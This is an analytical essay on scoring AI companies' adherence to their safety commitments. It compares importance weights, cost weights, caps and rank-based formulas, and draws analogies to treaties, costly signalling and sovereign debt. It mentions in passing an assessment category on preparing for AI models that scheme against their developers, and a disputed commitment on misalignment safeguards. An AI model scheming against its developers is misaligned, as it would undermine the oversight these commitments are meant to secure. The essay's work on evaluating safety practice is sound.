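| Developer | Tested commitments | Critics' view | Developers' view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 3 | 33% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Google | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| xAI | 2 | 0% | 50% |

OpenAI's delay of Astra (O1) counts as much in these scores as the risk tiers missing from its safety documents (O3). The disputes also affect the scores a lot, because each developer has so few tested commitments.

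### Weights by importance for safety

Many people who follow AI safety would object to treating a missing document and a stolen model as equally serious. Three assessments give more weight to what their makers consider important: AI Lab Watch (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman's website about what AI companies do for safety; the ratings by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management; and the Future of Life Institute's index.

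| Assessment | What it grades | Weights | Highest and lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Lab Watch | Mostly practice | Fixed, by importance and signal | Anthropic 27%, DeepSeek 1% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Stated policy | Fixed, by importance, within four equal parts | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Policy, practice and some adherence | Each reviewer's choice, within six equal domains | Anthropic C+, Mistral F |

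**AI Lab Watch** had seven categories. Risk assessment had the largest weight, at 27%, followed by preparation for models that scheme against their developers, at 21%. Planning had the smallest, at 6%. Stein-Perlman based the weights on how important each item was at the time and how much signal it gave, since outsiders learn little from an important practice they can't observe. The site also had a list of companies' commitments, but *AI companies commitments* explains that the list was "not connected to the scorecard". According to the Future of Life Institute, the site was last updated in September 2025.

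The category weights matter very little. If all seven categories count equally, Anthropic's score goes from 27% to 26%, OpenAI's goes from 17% to 15%, and no company moves by more than about two points. The only change in the order is that xAI draws level with Meta. This fits Dawes's argument, because the companies that did well in one category mostly did well in the others, and the largest weight was only 4.5 times the smallest. Cost weights are far more unequal, ranging from 1 to 1,000 in the example record, so a scorer can't assume they would matter as little.

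**SaferAI's ratings** cover only the text of companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored each of 65 criteria from 0 to 100% and gave more credit to firm commitments than to phrases such as "we may consider". They warn that companies may not follow through, and mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

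A company can therefore raise its SaferAI score by promising more, whether or not it delivers. An adherence score has nearly the opposite problem, because a company that makes few promises has few it can break. Rankings also change depending on what a score measures. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework was more explicit about some of its plans. AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind ahead, 21% to 5%.

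**The Future of Life Institute** leaves the weighting to its reviewers. They read the evidence on 37 indicators and grade each company in the domains they are assigned. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so a reviewer can treat one alarming fact as decisive. The institute acknowledges that this freedom makes it harder to keep grades consistent. It averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the result with other weights.

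Adherence is a small part of the index. One of the ten indicators on information sharing covers whether companies kept the pledges they made in Seoul. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, this one would make up one sixtieth of the overall grade.

#### Important but cheap

A commitment's importance can differ greatly from its cost. For example, a company might promise to set up and publish a whistleblowing policy, which tells employees how to report safety concerns and protects them when they do. Writing the policy and running a reporting channel might cost about $1 million, which would put the promise in the low band. Yet the policy could be very important, because outsiders have few other ways to learn what happens inside a company. The Future of Life Institute writes that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

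Suppose a developer breaks this promise but keeps another by holding back a dangerous model, at a cost of $1 billion. If the scorer considers the two promises equally important, the developer scores 50%. With cost weights of 1 and 1,000, it scores 99.9%. The higher figure reasonably measures how much the developer gave up to keep its word, but it would badly mislead an employee who wanted to know whether it was safe to report a problem.

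Importance weights have a weakness too, because choosing them requires a view about which dangers are most serious. Someone mainly worried about stolen models would choose different weights from someone mainly worried about scheming models, and no record of past promises can show which of them is right.

### Publishing the record without a total

Stein-Perlman wrote on AI Lab Watch that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls, and endorsed "the words more than the numbers". In the discussion of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a redesigned version of the site, a reader asked why it had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman didn't feel great about them. Stein-Perlman answered that they were "much better than nothing" and that more cautious alternatives would leave out a lot of real information.

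Another commenter wanted the percentages removed and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. This is hard to answer for a list of good practices, since a company could always do more. It is easier for an adherence score, where 100% means the developer kept every tested commitment. A weighted score of 50% is harder to interpret, because the reader has to know the weights.

Stein-Perlman was more cautious about broken promises. AI Lab Watch's *New page* announced a collection of "integrity incidents" at AI companies, but Stein-Perlman gave up on summing them up, citing "little confidence in my high-level judgments on the topic". One worry was that people would read too much into the length of a company's section. AI Lab Watch also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic talk more in public and make more commitments, which is good but gives them more incidents. This is a strong argument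 against counting broken promises, but a weaker one against an adherence score, which divides by the number of tested commitments.

Some organisations avoid scores entirely. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what companies' policies contain without grading them. This avoids false precision, but readers who need to compare companies will still form an overall impression, using weights they may never have thought about. If Dawes was right about intuition, those impressions could easily be less reliable than a crude formula.

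### Offsetting and caps

Many small successes can hide one large failure in a total, as in the ten-promise case. If a developer keeps n small promises, each with a weight of 1, and breaks a grave one with a weight of w, its score is n/(n + w). With 99 small promises instead of nine, and the same weight of 9 for the grave one, the score rises from 50% to 92%, although the breach is the same. The grave promise would then need a weight of 891 to hold the score down to 10%.

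Offsetting can also happen within a single indicator. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

One solution is a cap. A developer with a grave breach cannot score above a fixed level, such as 40%, no matter how many documents it publishes.

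An all-or-nothing test is the strictest version of this idea. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not publicly fulfilled all the components. Under that test, a company that missed one component fails just as one that published nothing does. Its tracker also gave letter grades, which preserve some of the differences between companies. Anthropic had the highest, a B-, and six companies got an F.

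The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic a C+ overall but only a D+ for existential safety, the domain about preparing for extreme risks from future systems. If no company's overall grade could be higher than its grade in that domain, Anthropic and OpenAI would each get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail. This cap would make it immediately clear that no company does well on extreme risks, but it would hide the difference between Meta, which scored 1.32 on the institute's numerical scale, and Mistral, which scored 0.33.

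Caps also raise the stakes of disputes over grave commitments. Suppose the example record included 20 routine safety reports that OpenAI had published as promised. If OpenAI kept O1 and O3 but broke O2, the promise about safeguards against misalignment, its equal-weighted score would be 22/23, or 96%. If O2 were classed as grave, with a cap of 40%, the score would be 40%. If OpenAI's reading of O2 is correct, the score is 100% with or without the cap. The cap would therefore increase the effect of the disagreement about one ambiguous sentence from four points to 60. A scorer who uses a cap should decide which commitments are grave before looking at the outcomes, and should also publish the uncapped score.

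## The case for weighting commitments by cost

A developer that keeps a promise to do what it would have done anyway shows very little about whether it keeps promises. This is the main argument for weighting commitments by cost.

Suppose that half of 100 developers take their promises seriously, the other half keep a promise only when it suits them, and outsiders can't tell which are which. All 100 have promised to publish a report that also helps them win customers, and all 100 publish it. After seeing one of them publish, an observer should still put the chance that it is a serious developer at 50%.

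Now suppose each developer faces a test that would cost it $1 billion. Of the 50 serious developers, 40 keep their promise and ten break it. Of the other 50, five keep it, perhaps because they had some other reason to wait. Of the 45 developers that kept the promise, 40 are serious, so the chance that any one of them is serious has risen from 50% to 89%, whereas a thousand more reports like the first would not have raised it.

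### Why countries keep most of their treaties

Political scientists had a similar argument about treaties in the 1990s. Several researchers had found that countries comply with most of their treaties although almost nobody punishes violations. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that violations are mostly management problems. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected that governments choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign those that require little of them.

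Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and at fifteen in a district that hasn't. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, and she can't tell whether they did by counting mistakes.

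Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This is nearly the definition of cost used here for AI commitments. The main difference is that they suggest estimating depth from the situation or trend when states signed, while the cost of a commitment depends on the situation when the commitment is tested.

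They also give a model of why shallow treaties are common. Two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and each would gain in the short run by cheating while the other keeps its word. The treaty therefore lasts only if each country expects the other to retaliate for long enough to wipe out that gain. In their example, two periods of retaliation are enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs. Even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. Countries unwilling to punish each other can sustain only small cuts, and they mostly comply with those.

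Much of the evidence comes from arms control. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles. The United States was not building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. The second agreement allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%. Environmental treaties show a similar pattern. Countries made most of the Montreal Protocol's cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before ratifying it.

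The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more demanding, and the signatories often broke it. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit, and Japan violated the treaty systematically and often in secret.

Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War required deep cuts but had no provisions for enforcement. One of them, START, cut the warheads it covered by 40%. Downs and colleagues answer that these treaties may be less deep than they look, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept the weapons no longer existed. This is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the approach. Depth depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise, and a researcher can revise that guess when a case doesn't fit. Anyone who estimates the cost of a developer's promise can do the same.

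*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) reports a more systematic check of fifty environmental agreements, only ten of which named a specific sanction or some other form of enforcement. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between them. They measured depth by how much countries had changed their behaviour since signing, so the correlation may partly mean that enforcement makes countries change more. Either way, large changes were uncommon under agreements without enforcement.

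AI developers probably have even more room to choose easy promises than governments negotiating treaties do. Other governments push for stronger commitments in a treaty, while a developer usually writes its own safety framework. A developer may therefore get a high unweighted score because it chose promises that were easy to keep.

#### The reply that most violations are not deliberate

The researchers whom Downs and colleagues criticised had a serious reply. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity to carry out what they had signed, and social or economic changes beyond anyone's control. If AI developers mostly break promises for reasons like these, temptation matters less, and therefore so does cost. For example, a company could break an expensive promise because two departments read it differently.

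The example record partly supports this reply, since the disputes over O2 (OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment) and O3 (its risk tiers) are largely about wording. But Downs points out that negotiators often leave a text ambiguous on purpose, because they could not have agreed on a clear one, and that the ambiguity is a convenient excuse afterwards. He suggests that if the ambiguity was accidental, the parties should be eager to clear it up once somebody notices. A scorer could apply this test to O2 by checking how soon OpenAI rewrote the sentence it called ambiguous, and whether the new version was weaker.

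#### Promises kept under threat

A developer may keep a costly promise because it fears a penalty, so cost alone doesn't make a kept promise good evidence. Downs and colleagues give the example of oil tankers. For more than twenty years, an international regime limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, but they discharged three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 the regulators switched to requiring expensive ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

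The tanker owners paid a lot to comply, but that doesn't show they had become more honest. Keeping a costly promise is better evidence of honesty when the developer could have broken it cheaply. Developers are roughly in this position under SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the assumed cost of keeping O1, OpenAI's promise to hold back a Critical model. If penalties became much larger, scorers would have to subtract them from the cost of keeping the promise.

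### Costly signals

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s: how a good firm can prove its quality to outsiders. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper about environmental ratings, summarises the standard answer, which is that a signal is informative only if it is so expensive that low-quality firms won't imitate it. Decommissioning a coal boiler meets this condition, while endorsing a voluntary framework or publishing a net-zero pledge doesn't.

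The best-known version of this theory in international relations is in Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can **sink costs** by paying for something now, such as mobilising troops, or **tie hands** by creating a penalty for backing down later, for instance with a public threat that would embarrass the government if it did nothing. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

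An AI developer that publishes a commitment constrains itself at least a little, but it loses nothing by publishing unless it later breaks the commitment and people object. If it delays a finished model to keep the commitment, it gives up revenue.

A published promise is a stronger signal when breaking it would hurt the developer more. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) cite several studies consistent with government leaders being penalized for backing down from threats, but write that there is less evidence that the penalty is typically large enough to bind them. In their model, if the penalty is too small, governments that would back down sometimes make the same threats as governments that would fight. If this is also true of AI developers, serious and unserious ones will publish similar promises, and outsiders won't be able to tell them apart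 until an expensive test.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI. It gives public commitments to test and evaluate models as an example of tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as an example of sunk costs. It also adds installment costs and reducible costs. Installment costs, such as the cost of continuing to verify AI systems, fall due in the future whatever happens. The sender pays reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, as with an investment in models that are easier to interpret.

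An adherence score misses any expensive restraint that a developer never publicly promised. In one of the report's cases, Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The score would count that delay only if Anthropic had publicly promised it beforehand.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. This matters for scoring because an outsider's dollar estimate can differ from what the company believed it was giving up. If the score is meant to show how strongly a developer is inclined to keep its word, it should use the company's belief.

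Quek (2020) introduced the four types in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* and tested them in experiments. For three of them, people found a low-cost signal no more credible than a free one, but found a high-cost signal much more credible. For the fourth, reducible costs, even a small cost made a signal more credible. Quek measured what people believed, not whether they were right, but the results suggest that giving low-cost promises very little weight would match how many people already judge them.

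#### What an expensive promise can't rule out

A developer might also keep an expensive promise to look trustworthy until something more valuable comes along. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem for governments, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained, wait until AI had given it an overwhelming advantage, and then break its word. Costs that look large today might be trivial compared with what it would gain.

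They add that intentions change, because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. Both problems apply to companies. A developer that expects to earn trillions of dollars from a future model could reasonably spend $1 billion on its reputation now, and its next chief executive might not care about the last one's promises. So if O1 cost OpenAI $1 billion, that is decent evidence about how OpenAI would behave in a $2 billion test under the same management, but much weaker evidence about a $200 billion test.

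### The Open Government Partnership's stars

The Open Government Partnership has graded promises by ambition as well as by completion. It is a voluntary international initiative in which national and local governments commit to specific steps towards openness. Independent researchers then review what each government did. They give a star to a commitment that meets four criteria, which Yoon, in *Seoul Final Report 2017*, sets out:

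- The commitment is specific enough for a reviewer to judge its potential impact.
- Its wording makes clear how it relates to access to information, civic participation or public accountability.
- It would have a "transformative" impact if the government carried it out completely. The lower grades are none, minor and moderate.
- The government has completed it, or has made substantial progress.

Seoul made four commitments for 2017. It completed two and substantially completed the other two, so a simple count that treated substantial completion as completion would give it 100%. None of the four had transformative potential, and the city received no stars.

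One commitment was to make the minutes of city committees easier to find. The city redesigned its website so that visitors could reach them in five clicks instead of eight. Yoon rated this commitment complete but judged that it had made the government only marginally more open. Some members of civil society groups also said that the city had relabelled projects already under way as commitments. If so, keeping those commitments added almost nothing to the city's costs.

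No number of easy commitments adds up to a star, so stars solve one problem that weights don't. If the requirement for a star were "in the high cost band or above" instead of "transformative", only O1 and A2 (Anthropic's refusal of unrestricted military use) would earn one in the example record. But a count of stars leaves out failures. A government that keeps one transformative commitment and breaks three has as many stars as a government that makes one and keeps it.

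The criteria also measure potential impact, which is closer to importance than to cost. Seoul's four commitments can't show whether governments complete ambitious commitments less often than easy ones. Burton and Kirton studied that question for the G7 and reached opposite answers.

### Calculating the score

A scorer can produce a cost-weighted score in seven steps. OpenAI's four commitments serve as the example.

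1. **List the commitments.** Include only specific public promises, and decide in advance when to split one promise into several. OpenAI has O1 to O4.
2. **Identify the tests.** Find an occasion on which each promise applied. O4, the pledge to hold back risky models whatever rivals did, drops out here because OpenAI weakened it before any clear test.
3. **Estimate the cost of each test.** For a delay, this is roughly the number of weeks that the promise added, multiplied by the profit lost per week. If OpenAI would have paused for half of the time anyway because of the Hugging Face incident, only the other half counts. The cost bands give $1 billion for O1, $30 million for O2 and $1 million for O3.
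4. **Rank the tests by cost.** O1 comes first, O2 second and O3 third.
5. **Convert the ranks or costs into weights**, using one of the formulas below.
6. **Code the outcomes.** O1 counts as kept. O2 and O3 are disputed, and the example follows the critics in coding both as broken.
7. **Add up the weights of the kept commitments** and divide by the total weight.

Scorers code outcomes after estimating costs because someone who already knows that a developer broke a promise can easily talk themselves into a cost estimate that makes the breach look better or worse. Ideally, one person would estimate the costs and another would code the outcomes.

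#### Four formulas

In these formulas, n is the number of tested commitments, i is a commitment's rank (1 for the costliest) and cᵢ is its cost.

**Rank-sum weights** fall in equal steps from the costliest commitment to the cheapest:

wᵢ = 2(n + 1 − i) / (n(n + 1))

With three commitments, the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1.

**Rank-order centroid weights** fall more steeply:

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

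For O1, the rank-order centroid weight is (1/3) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 61%. Suppose the scorer trusts only the ranking. Any set of weights is then acceptable if a costlier commitment never counts for less than a less costly one. Such weights are called order-respecting. With three commitments, the most extreme sets give all the weight to the costliest, split it equally between the top two, or split it equally among all three. The rank-order centroid is the average of these extremes, so it is a natural choice when there is no reason to prefer one acceptable set over another.

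**Dollar weights** are proportional to the estimated costs:

wᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

**Logarithmic weights** use the logarithm of each cost in place of the cost itself:

wᵢ = log cᵢ / (log c₁ + log c₂ + … + log cₙ)

Weights that shrink the gaps between costs have a flaw, described below, that makes them unsuitable for this purpose. They are tempting because costs can range from $1 million to $1 billion.

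#### OpenAI's score

O1 is the only one of the three that counts as kept, so OpenAI's score is simply O1's weight.

| Method | O1 (kept), which is also the score | O2 (broken) | O3 (broken) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Rank-sum | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Rank-order centroid | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Dollar weights | 97% | 2.9% | 0.1% |

Every row uses the same facts and coding, but OpenAI looks unreliable in the first and almost perfect in the last. Anyone who publishes a cost-weighted score therefore has to state their formula and should probably show the equal-weighted score next to it.

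Rank-based weights depend on how many commitments the scorer ranks together. With rank-order centroid weights, the costlier of two commitments gets 75%, while the costliest of three gets 61%, so comparing developers with different numbers of tests could be unfair. A scorer can avoid this by ranking all eight tested commitments in the example record together and giving commitments in the same cost band the average weight for their ranks. This hardly changes OpenAI's score, which becomes 48% with rank-sum weights and stays at 61% with rank-order centroid weights.

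#### Why logarithms fail

With logarithmic weights, the score depends on the unit of money. In dollars, the base-10 logarithms of the three costs are 9, 7.5 and 6, and OpenAI scores 40%. In millions of dollars, they are 3, 1.5 and 0, and OpenAI scores 67%. In billions, they are 0, −1.5 and −3, so the formula gives no weight to O1, the most expensive commitment, and the most weight to O3, the cheapest, and OpenAI scores 0%.

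This happens because changing the unit adds or subtracts the same amount from every logarithm, which changes the ratios between them. With dollar weights, a new unit multiplies every cost by the same number, which cancels out.

A scorer who wants a compromise between equal weights and dollar weights can use a power of the cost, such as its square root. The unit cancels out here too. Square roots give OpenAI 83% and fourth roots give it 63%. The scorer still has to choose the power, but readers can see that choice, whereas they could easily miss that a score depended on whether a spreadsheet listed costs in dollars or millions of dollars.

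#### The effective number of commitments

A score of 97% from three commitments looks like a summary of three events. The effective number of commitments is a way to check whether it really is one:

effective number = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The result is n when all n weights are equal and 1 when one commitment has all the weight. Economists use the same calculation to measure market concentration.

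OpenAI's effective number of commitments is 3 with equal weights, 2.57 with rank-sum weights, 2.16 with rank-order centroid weights and about 1.06 with dollar weights. The dollar-weighted score therefore depends almost entirely on the delay of Astra (O1), which is coded as kept based mostly on OpenAI's own account. If O1 were coded as broken and the other two commitments as kept, the score would be 67% with equal weights and 3% with dollar weights.

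Adding more commitments may not help. If the record also contained 20 routine reports that cost $1 million each, the effective number would rise only from 1.06 to 1.10. When the number is this close to 1, a reader would learn more from a sentence about the one event than from the percentage.

#### Which weights the argument supports

The case for cost weights is that expensive tests reveal more than cheap ones. This justifies giving O1 more weight than O3, but not a thousand times more, because what an observer learns from a test doesn't keep growing in proportion to its cost. In the example of the 100 developers, one $1 billion test raised the chance that a developer was serious from 50% to 89%. A test costing 30 times as much could add at most another 11 percentage points.

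Rank-based weights are easier to defend than dollar weights for measuring how strongly a developer is inclined to keep its word. The rank-order centroid is a sensible default because it requires only a ranking of the commitments by cost. Dollar weights are better for measuring what share of the total cost of its promises a developer paid when those promises came due.

### The incentive to promise less

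An obvious objection is that such scores would lead developers to stop making expensive promises. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a developer has made three promises that cost $1 million each and has kept them all, so it scores 100%. It is considering a fourth, which would cost $1 billion and which it thinks it has a 50% chance of keeping. Making the promise can't raise its score, and would lower its expected score to 88% with equal weights, 74% with rank-order centroid weights and 50% with dollar weights.

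Every adherence score discourages risky promises to some extent, but cost weights strengthen this effect for the promises that matter most to the score. In the example record, all three developers that had made open-ended pledges to hold back or pause have already weakened or dropped them, even without pressure from such a score.

Some scholars made a similar objection to enforcing treaties, arguing that the threat of punishment makes states less willing to join. Downs disagreed, and presented data from twenty-one environmental agreements which suggested that enforcement was less of an obstacle to expanding agreements than the critics thought. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, since a state that stays out of a treaty may lose the benefits of other states' cooperation, while a developer that promises nothing may lose very little.

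The better reply is to report what each developer promised beside what it kept. With the assumed costs, and with all the disputed commitments coded as broken, the figures are:

| Developer | Cost of tested promises | Cost of those it kept | Dollar-weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $1,031 million | $1,000 million | 97% |
| Anthropic | $1,001 million | $1,000 million | 99.9% |
| Google | $1 million | $0 | 0% |
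| xAI | $31 million | $0 | 0% |
| Cautious developer (invented) | $3 million | $3 million | 100% |

The cautious developer has the best percentage, but the second column shows how little it put at risk. If a developer with a 100% score made and kept another promise costing $1 billion, its percentage would stay the same but its figure in the second column would rise. Extravagant promises that never come due would not help, because the table includes only promises that have been tested.

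This reply works only if people read both columns. A journalist with room for one number will probably quote the percentage, and a developer that scores 100% will certainly use it in its marketing. It also matters which promises disappear. The public loses only false reassurance when a developer stops making promises it never intended to keep, but it loses something real when a developer withholds a promise it would have tried hard to keep but was unsure it could.

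Conditional promises could preserve some costly commitments that developers might otherwise avoid. AI Lab Watch recommends them for measures that would be worthwhile if every leading developer took them but costly and ineffective for one developer alone. The developer commits to act if it gets assurance that the others will too, and explains what would count as assurance. Because competitors would be held back as well, keeping such a promise should cost less than acting alone, so a developer has less reason to avoid making it. But the condition may never be met, in which case the promise is never tested and can't be scored.

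## The objection that breaking a cheap promise is the worse sign

Cost weights lower a developer's score most when it breaks an expensive promise, but there is a good argument for lowering it most when the promise was cheap. Suppose one developer fails to publish a report that would have taken an employee a week to write. Another promises to hold back a model, does so for three months, then releases it too early because competitors are taking its customers. The first developer broke its word to avoid a slight inconvenience, while the second gave in to pressure that would have swayed many otherwise reliable companies. Most people would trust the first developer less, yet cost weights hardly lower its score.

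### The threshold model

In a simple model of the argument, each developer has a willingness to bear cost, W, which is the most it would give up to keep a promise. It keeps a commitment that costs c if W is greater than c, and breaks it otherwise. Outsiders can estimate c and see whether the developer kept the commitment, but they can't observe W.

A kept promise therefore gives a lower bound on W, and a breach gives an upper bound. If a developer breaks a $1 billion promise, its W is at most $1 billion but could still be $900 million, which is enough to keep any promise in the low or middle cost band. Breaking a $1 million promise limits W to at most $1 million, and the model implies that the developer would break every more expensive promise too.

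To compare how informative these outcomes are, suppose W is equally likely to fall in each of five ranges: $100,000 to $1 million, $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, $100 million to $1 billion, and $1 billion to $10 billion.

| Outcome | What it implies | Ranges ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million promise kept | W is above $1 million | 1 of 5 |
| $1 million promise broken | W is at most $1 million | 4 of 5 |
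| $1 billion promise kept | W is above $1 billion | 4 of 5 |
| $1 billion promise broken | W is at most $1 billion | 1 of 5 |

Cost-weighted scores give each commitment a single weight, whether the developer keeps it or breaks it. A higher weight for costly commitments makes sense when they are kept, because keeping a costly promise reveals more about a developer than keeping a cheap one. But breaking a cheap promise reveals more than breaking a costly one, so a single weight can't suit both outcomes.

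The model's main weakness is that it assumes the same W for every promise. A company might give up $1 billion to avoid releasing a dangerous AI model, but refuse to spend $1 million on a report that it considers pointless. Breaking its promise to publish the report would show that the company didn't care about the report. People could fairly complain, since nobody forced the company to make that promise, but the broken promise would be weak evidence about whether it would release the dangerous model.

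### Two types of developer

Real developers are less consistent than the threshold model assumes, so it helps to use probabilities. Suppose again that there are two types of developer, this time with invented figures. A reliable developer keeps 95% of its cheap promises and 60% of its expensive ones, while an opportunist keeps 60% of its cheap promises and 5% of its expensive ones.

| Outcome | Reliable | Opportunist | Strength of the evidence |
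| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap promise kept | 95% | 60% | 1.6 to 1 for reliable |
| Cheap promise broken | 5% | 40% | 8 to 1 for opportunist |
| Expensive promise kept | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 for reliable |
| Expensive promise broken | 40% | 95% | 2.4 to 1 for opportunist |

The last column divides the larger percentage by the smaller. An observer who starts out thinking the two types equally likely should put the chance that a developer is an opportunist at 89% after it breaks a cheap promise and 70% after it breaks an expensive one. It would take five kept cheap promises to cancel out one broken cheap promise, and two to cancel out one broken expensive promise.

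Economists use similar models for governments that borrow. *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, by Amador and Phelan, describes two types of government, one that cannot default and one that can default at any time. The second type imitates the first when it borrows, so lenders can identify it only when it defaults. A single default is conclusive in this model, whereas even a reliable developer in the table sometimes breaks a promise. The model also lets a government switch types without lenders seeing it, much as a company might after a change of management.

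### Neglect and unwillingness

The 8-to-1 figure depends heavily on the assumption that reliable developers break only 5% of their cheap promises. Companies can easily break a cheap promise without deciding to. For example, an employee leaves and nobody takes over the quarterly report, or two teams each assume the other is publishing it.

Suppose neglect leads reliable developers to break 20% of their cheap promises, while opportunists still break 40%. A cheap breach then favors opportunism by 2 to 1 instead of 8 to 1, which is slightly weaker evidence than an expensive breach. The two kinds of breach are equally strong evidence when reliable developers break about 17% of their cheap promises. If reliable developers break 20% and opportunists are just as careless as well as unwilling, opportunists break about 49%, and the ratio is 2.5 to 1. The objection therefore depends on how often well-meaning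 developers break cheap promises through neglect, and nobody seems to have a good estimate.

Neglect is a less plausible excuse for breaking an expensive promise, because somebody senior usually has to decide whether to release a flagship model. Some evidence from psychology suggests that people act more deliberately on tasks that take more effort. Bagozzi, Yi and Baumgartner (1990), in *The Level of Effort Required for Behaviour as a Moderator*, assigned 166 business students to a task that took either little or much effort. When it took much effort, the students' attitudes affected their behaviour only through their intentions. But this was a questionnaire study of students, so it is weak evidence about companies.

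A scorer can partly separate neglect from unwillingness by checking how the developer responds when someone points out the breach. A company that forgot a cheap promise can fix the problem cheaply. Suppose that reliable developers fix 90% of such breaches within a month and opportunists fix 40%. An unfixed breach is then 12-to-1 evidence for an opportunist, even with the higher rate of neglect. A fixed breach is almost neutral, at 1.1 to 1 in favour of a reliable developer.

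Neglect can also be dangerous in itself. A company that forgets its reports might also forget to cancel a former employee's access to its model weights, which would cost almost nothing. A score should therefore count neglected promises in full if it is meant to show whether a developer is competent, but discount them if it is meant to show whether the developer would delay a product.

### Governments that default in good times

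Government debt is a useful comparison because governments make the same promise to repay both when keeping it is easy and when it is hard. Tomz (2007), in *Reputation and International Cooperation*, studied three centuries of lending to governments. Some governments pay even in bad times, some pay only in good times, and some don't pay reliably even in good times. Lenders can't directly observe which kind of government they are dealing with, so they have to interpret each payment or default in light of the economy at the time.

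If a government defaults during a slump, lenders learn that it doesn't always pay, but it may still pay in good times. If it defaults during a boom, they lose that hope too. Tomz argues that a government changes its reputation when it does something investors did not expect. So a government that everyone expects to default in a slump loses little reputation by defaulting, and can gain a lot by paying. Alberto Hueyo, an Argentine finance minister whom Tomz quotes, said it was "a thousand times more valuable" to honour commitments in hard times, when everyone else was failing to.

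Some of the evidence fits this account. *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* (Tomz and Wright 2013), a review of the field, reports that half of the countries that defaulted after a natural disaster could borrow normally again within three years. Among defaulting countries in general, half still could not do so seven years after the default had ended. This suggests lenders forgive a default more easily when the country has a good excuse. But lenders also care how much they lost. Countries that imposed losses of more than 50% took longer to regain access to credit.

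A country's record also affects the interest it pays. Among 30 governments that borrowed in 1872, those with a good record paid about 5.5%, while past defaulters and new borrowers paid more than 8%. The extra interest does not seem to have been a punishment. A study of government bonds from 1850 to 1983 found that investors earned no excess returns, which they would have earned if rates had been higher than the risk justified. This suggests that lenders use a record to predict future defaults, as the two-type calculation does. The 1872 figures don't separate defaults in slumps from defaults in booms, so they can't show that lenders punish a default more when repayment would have been easier.

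Governments also default in good times surprisingly often. *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?* (Tomz and Wright, 2007) compared defaults since 1820 with economic output. Only 60% of defaults began when output was below trend, and on average it was just 1.6% below. Standard models predict that nearly all defaults happen below trend, with an average gap of more than 8%. The paper also found that some governments kept paying through bad times. If output is a good measure of what repayment costs, cost explains much less about who pays than the threshold model implies.

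But output may be a poor measure of a government's ability to pay. It can have trouble paying because its exports or tax revenue have collapsed while the wider economy is still doing well. Annual figures can also miss a short, sharp slump. Another study, which used quarterly data on 23 defaults, found a strong link between low output and default. Scorers of AI developers have the same problem, because many of the broken promises they record as cheap to keep might turn out to have been expensive if outsiders could see what the company saw.

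Lenders also pay attention to smaller signs. Fourakis (2022) used the prices of insurance against government default to study how investors react to news. When a government ran a larger deficit than forecasters expected, investors raised their estimate of its chance of default. The increase was larger than the extra debt alone could explain, so investors seem to have learned something about the government itself.

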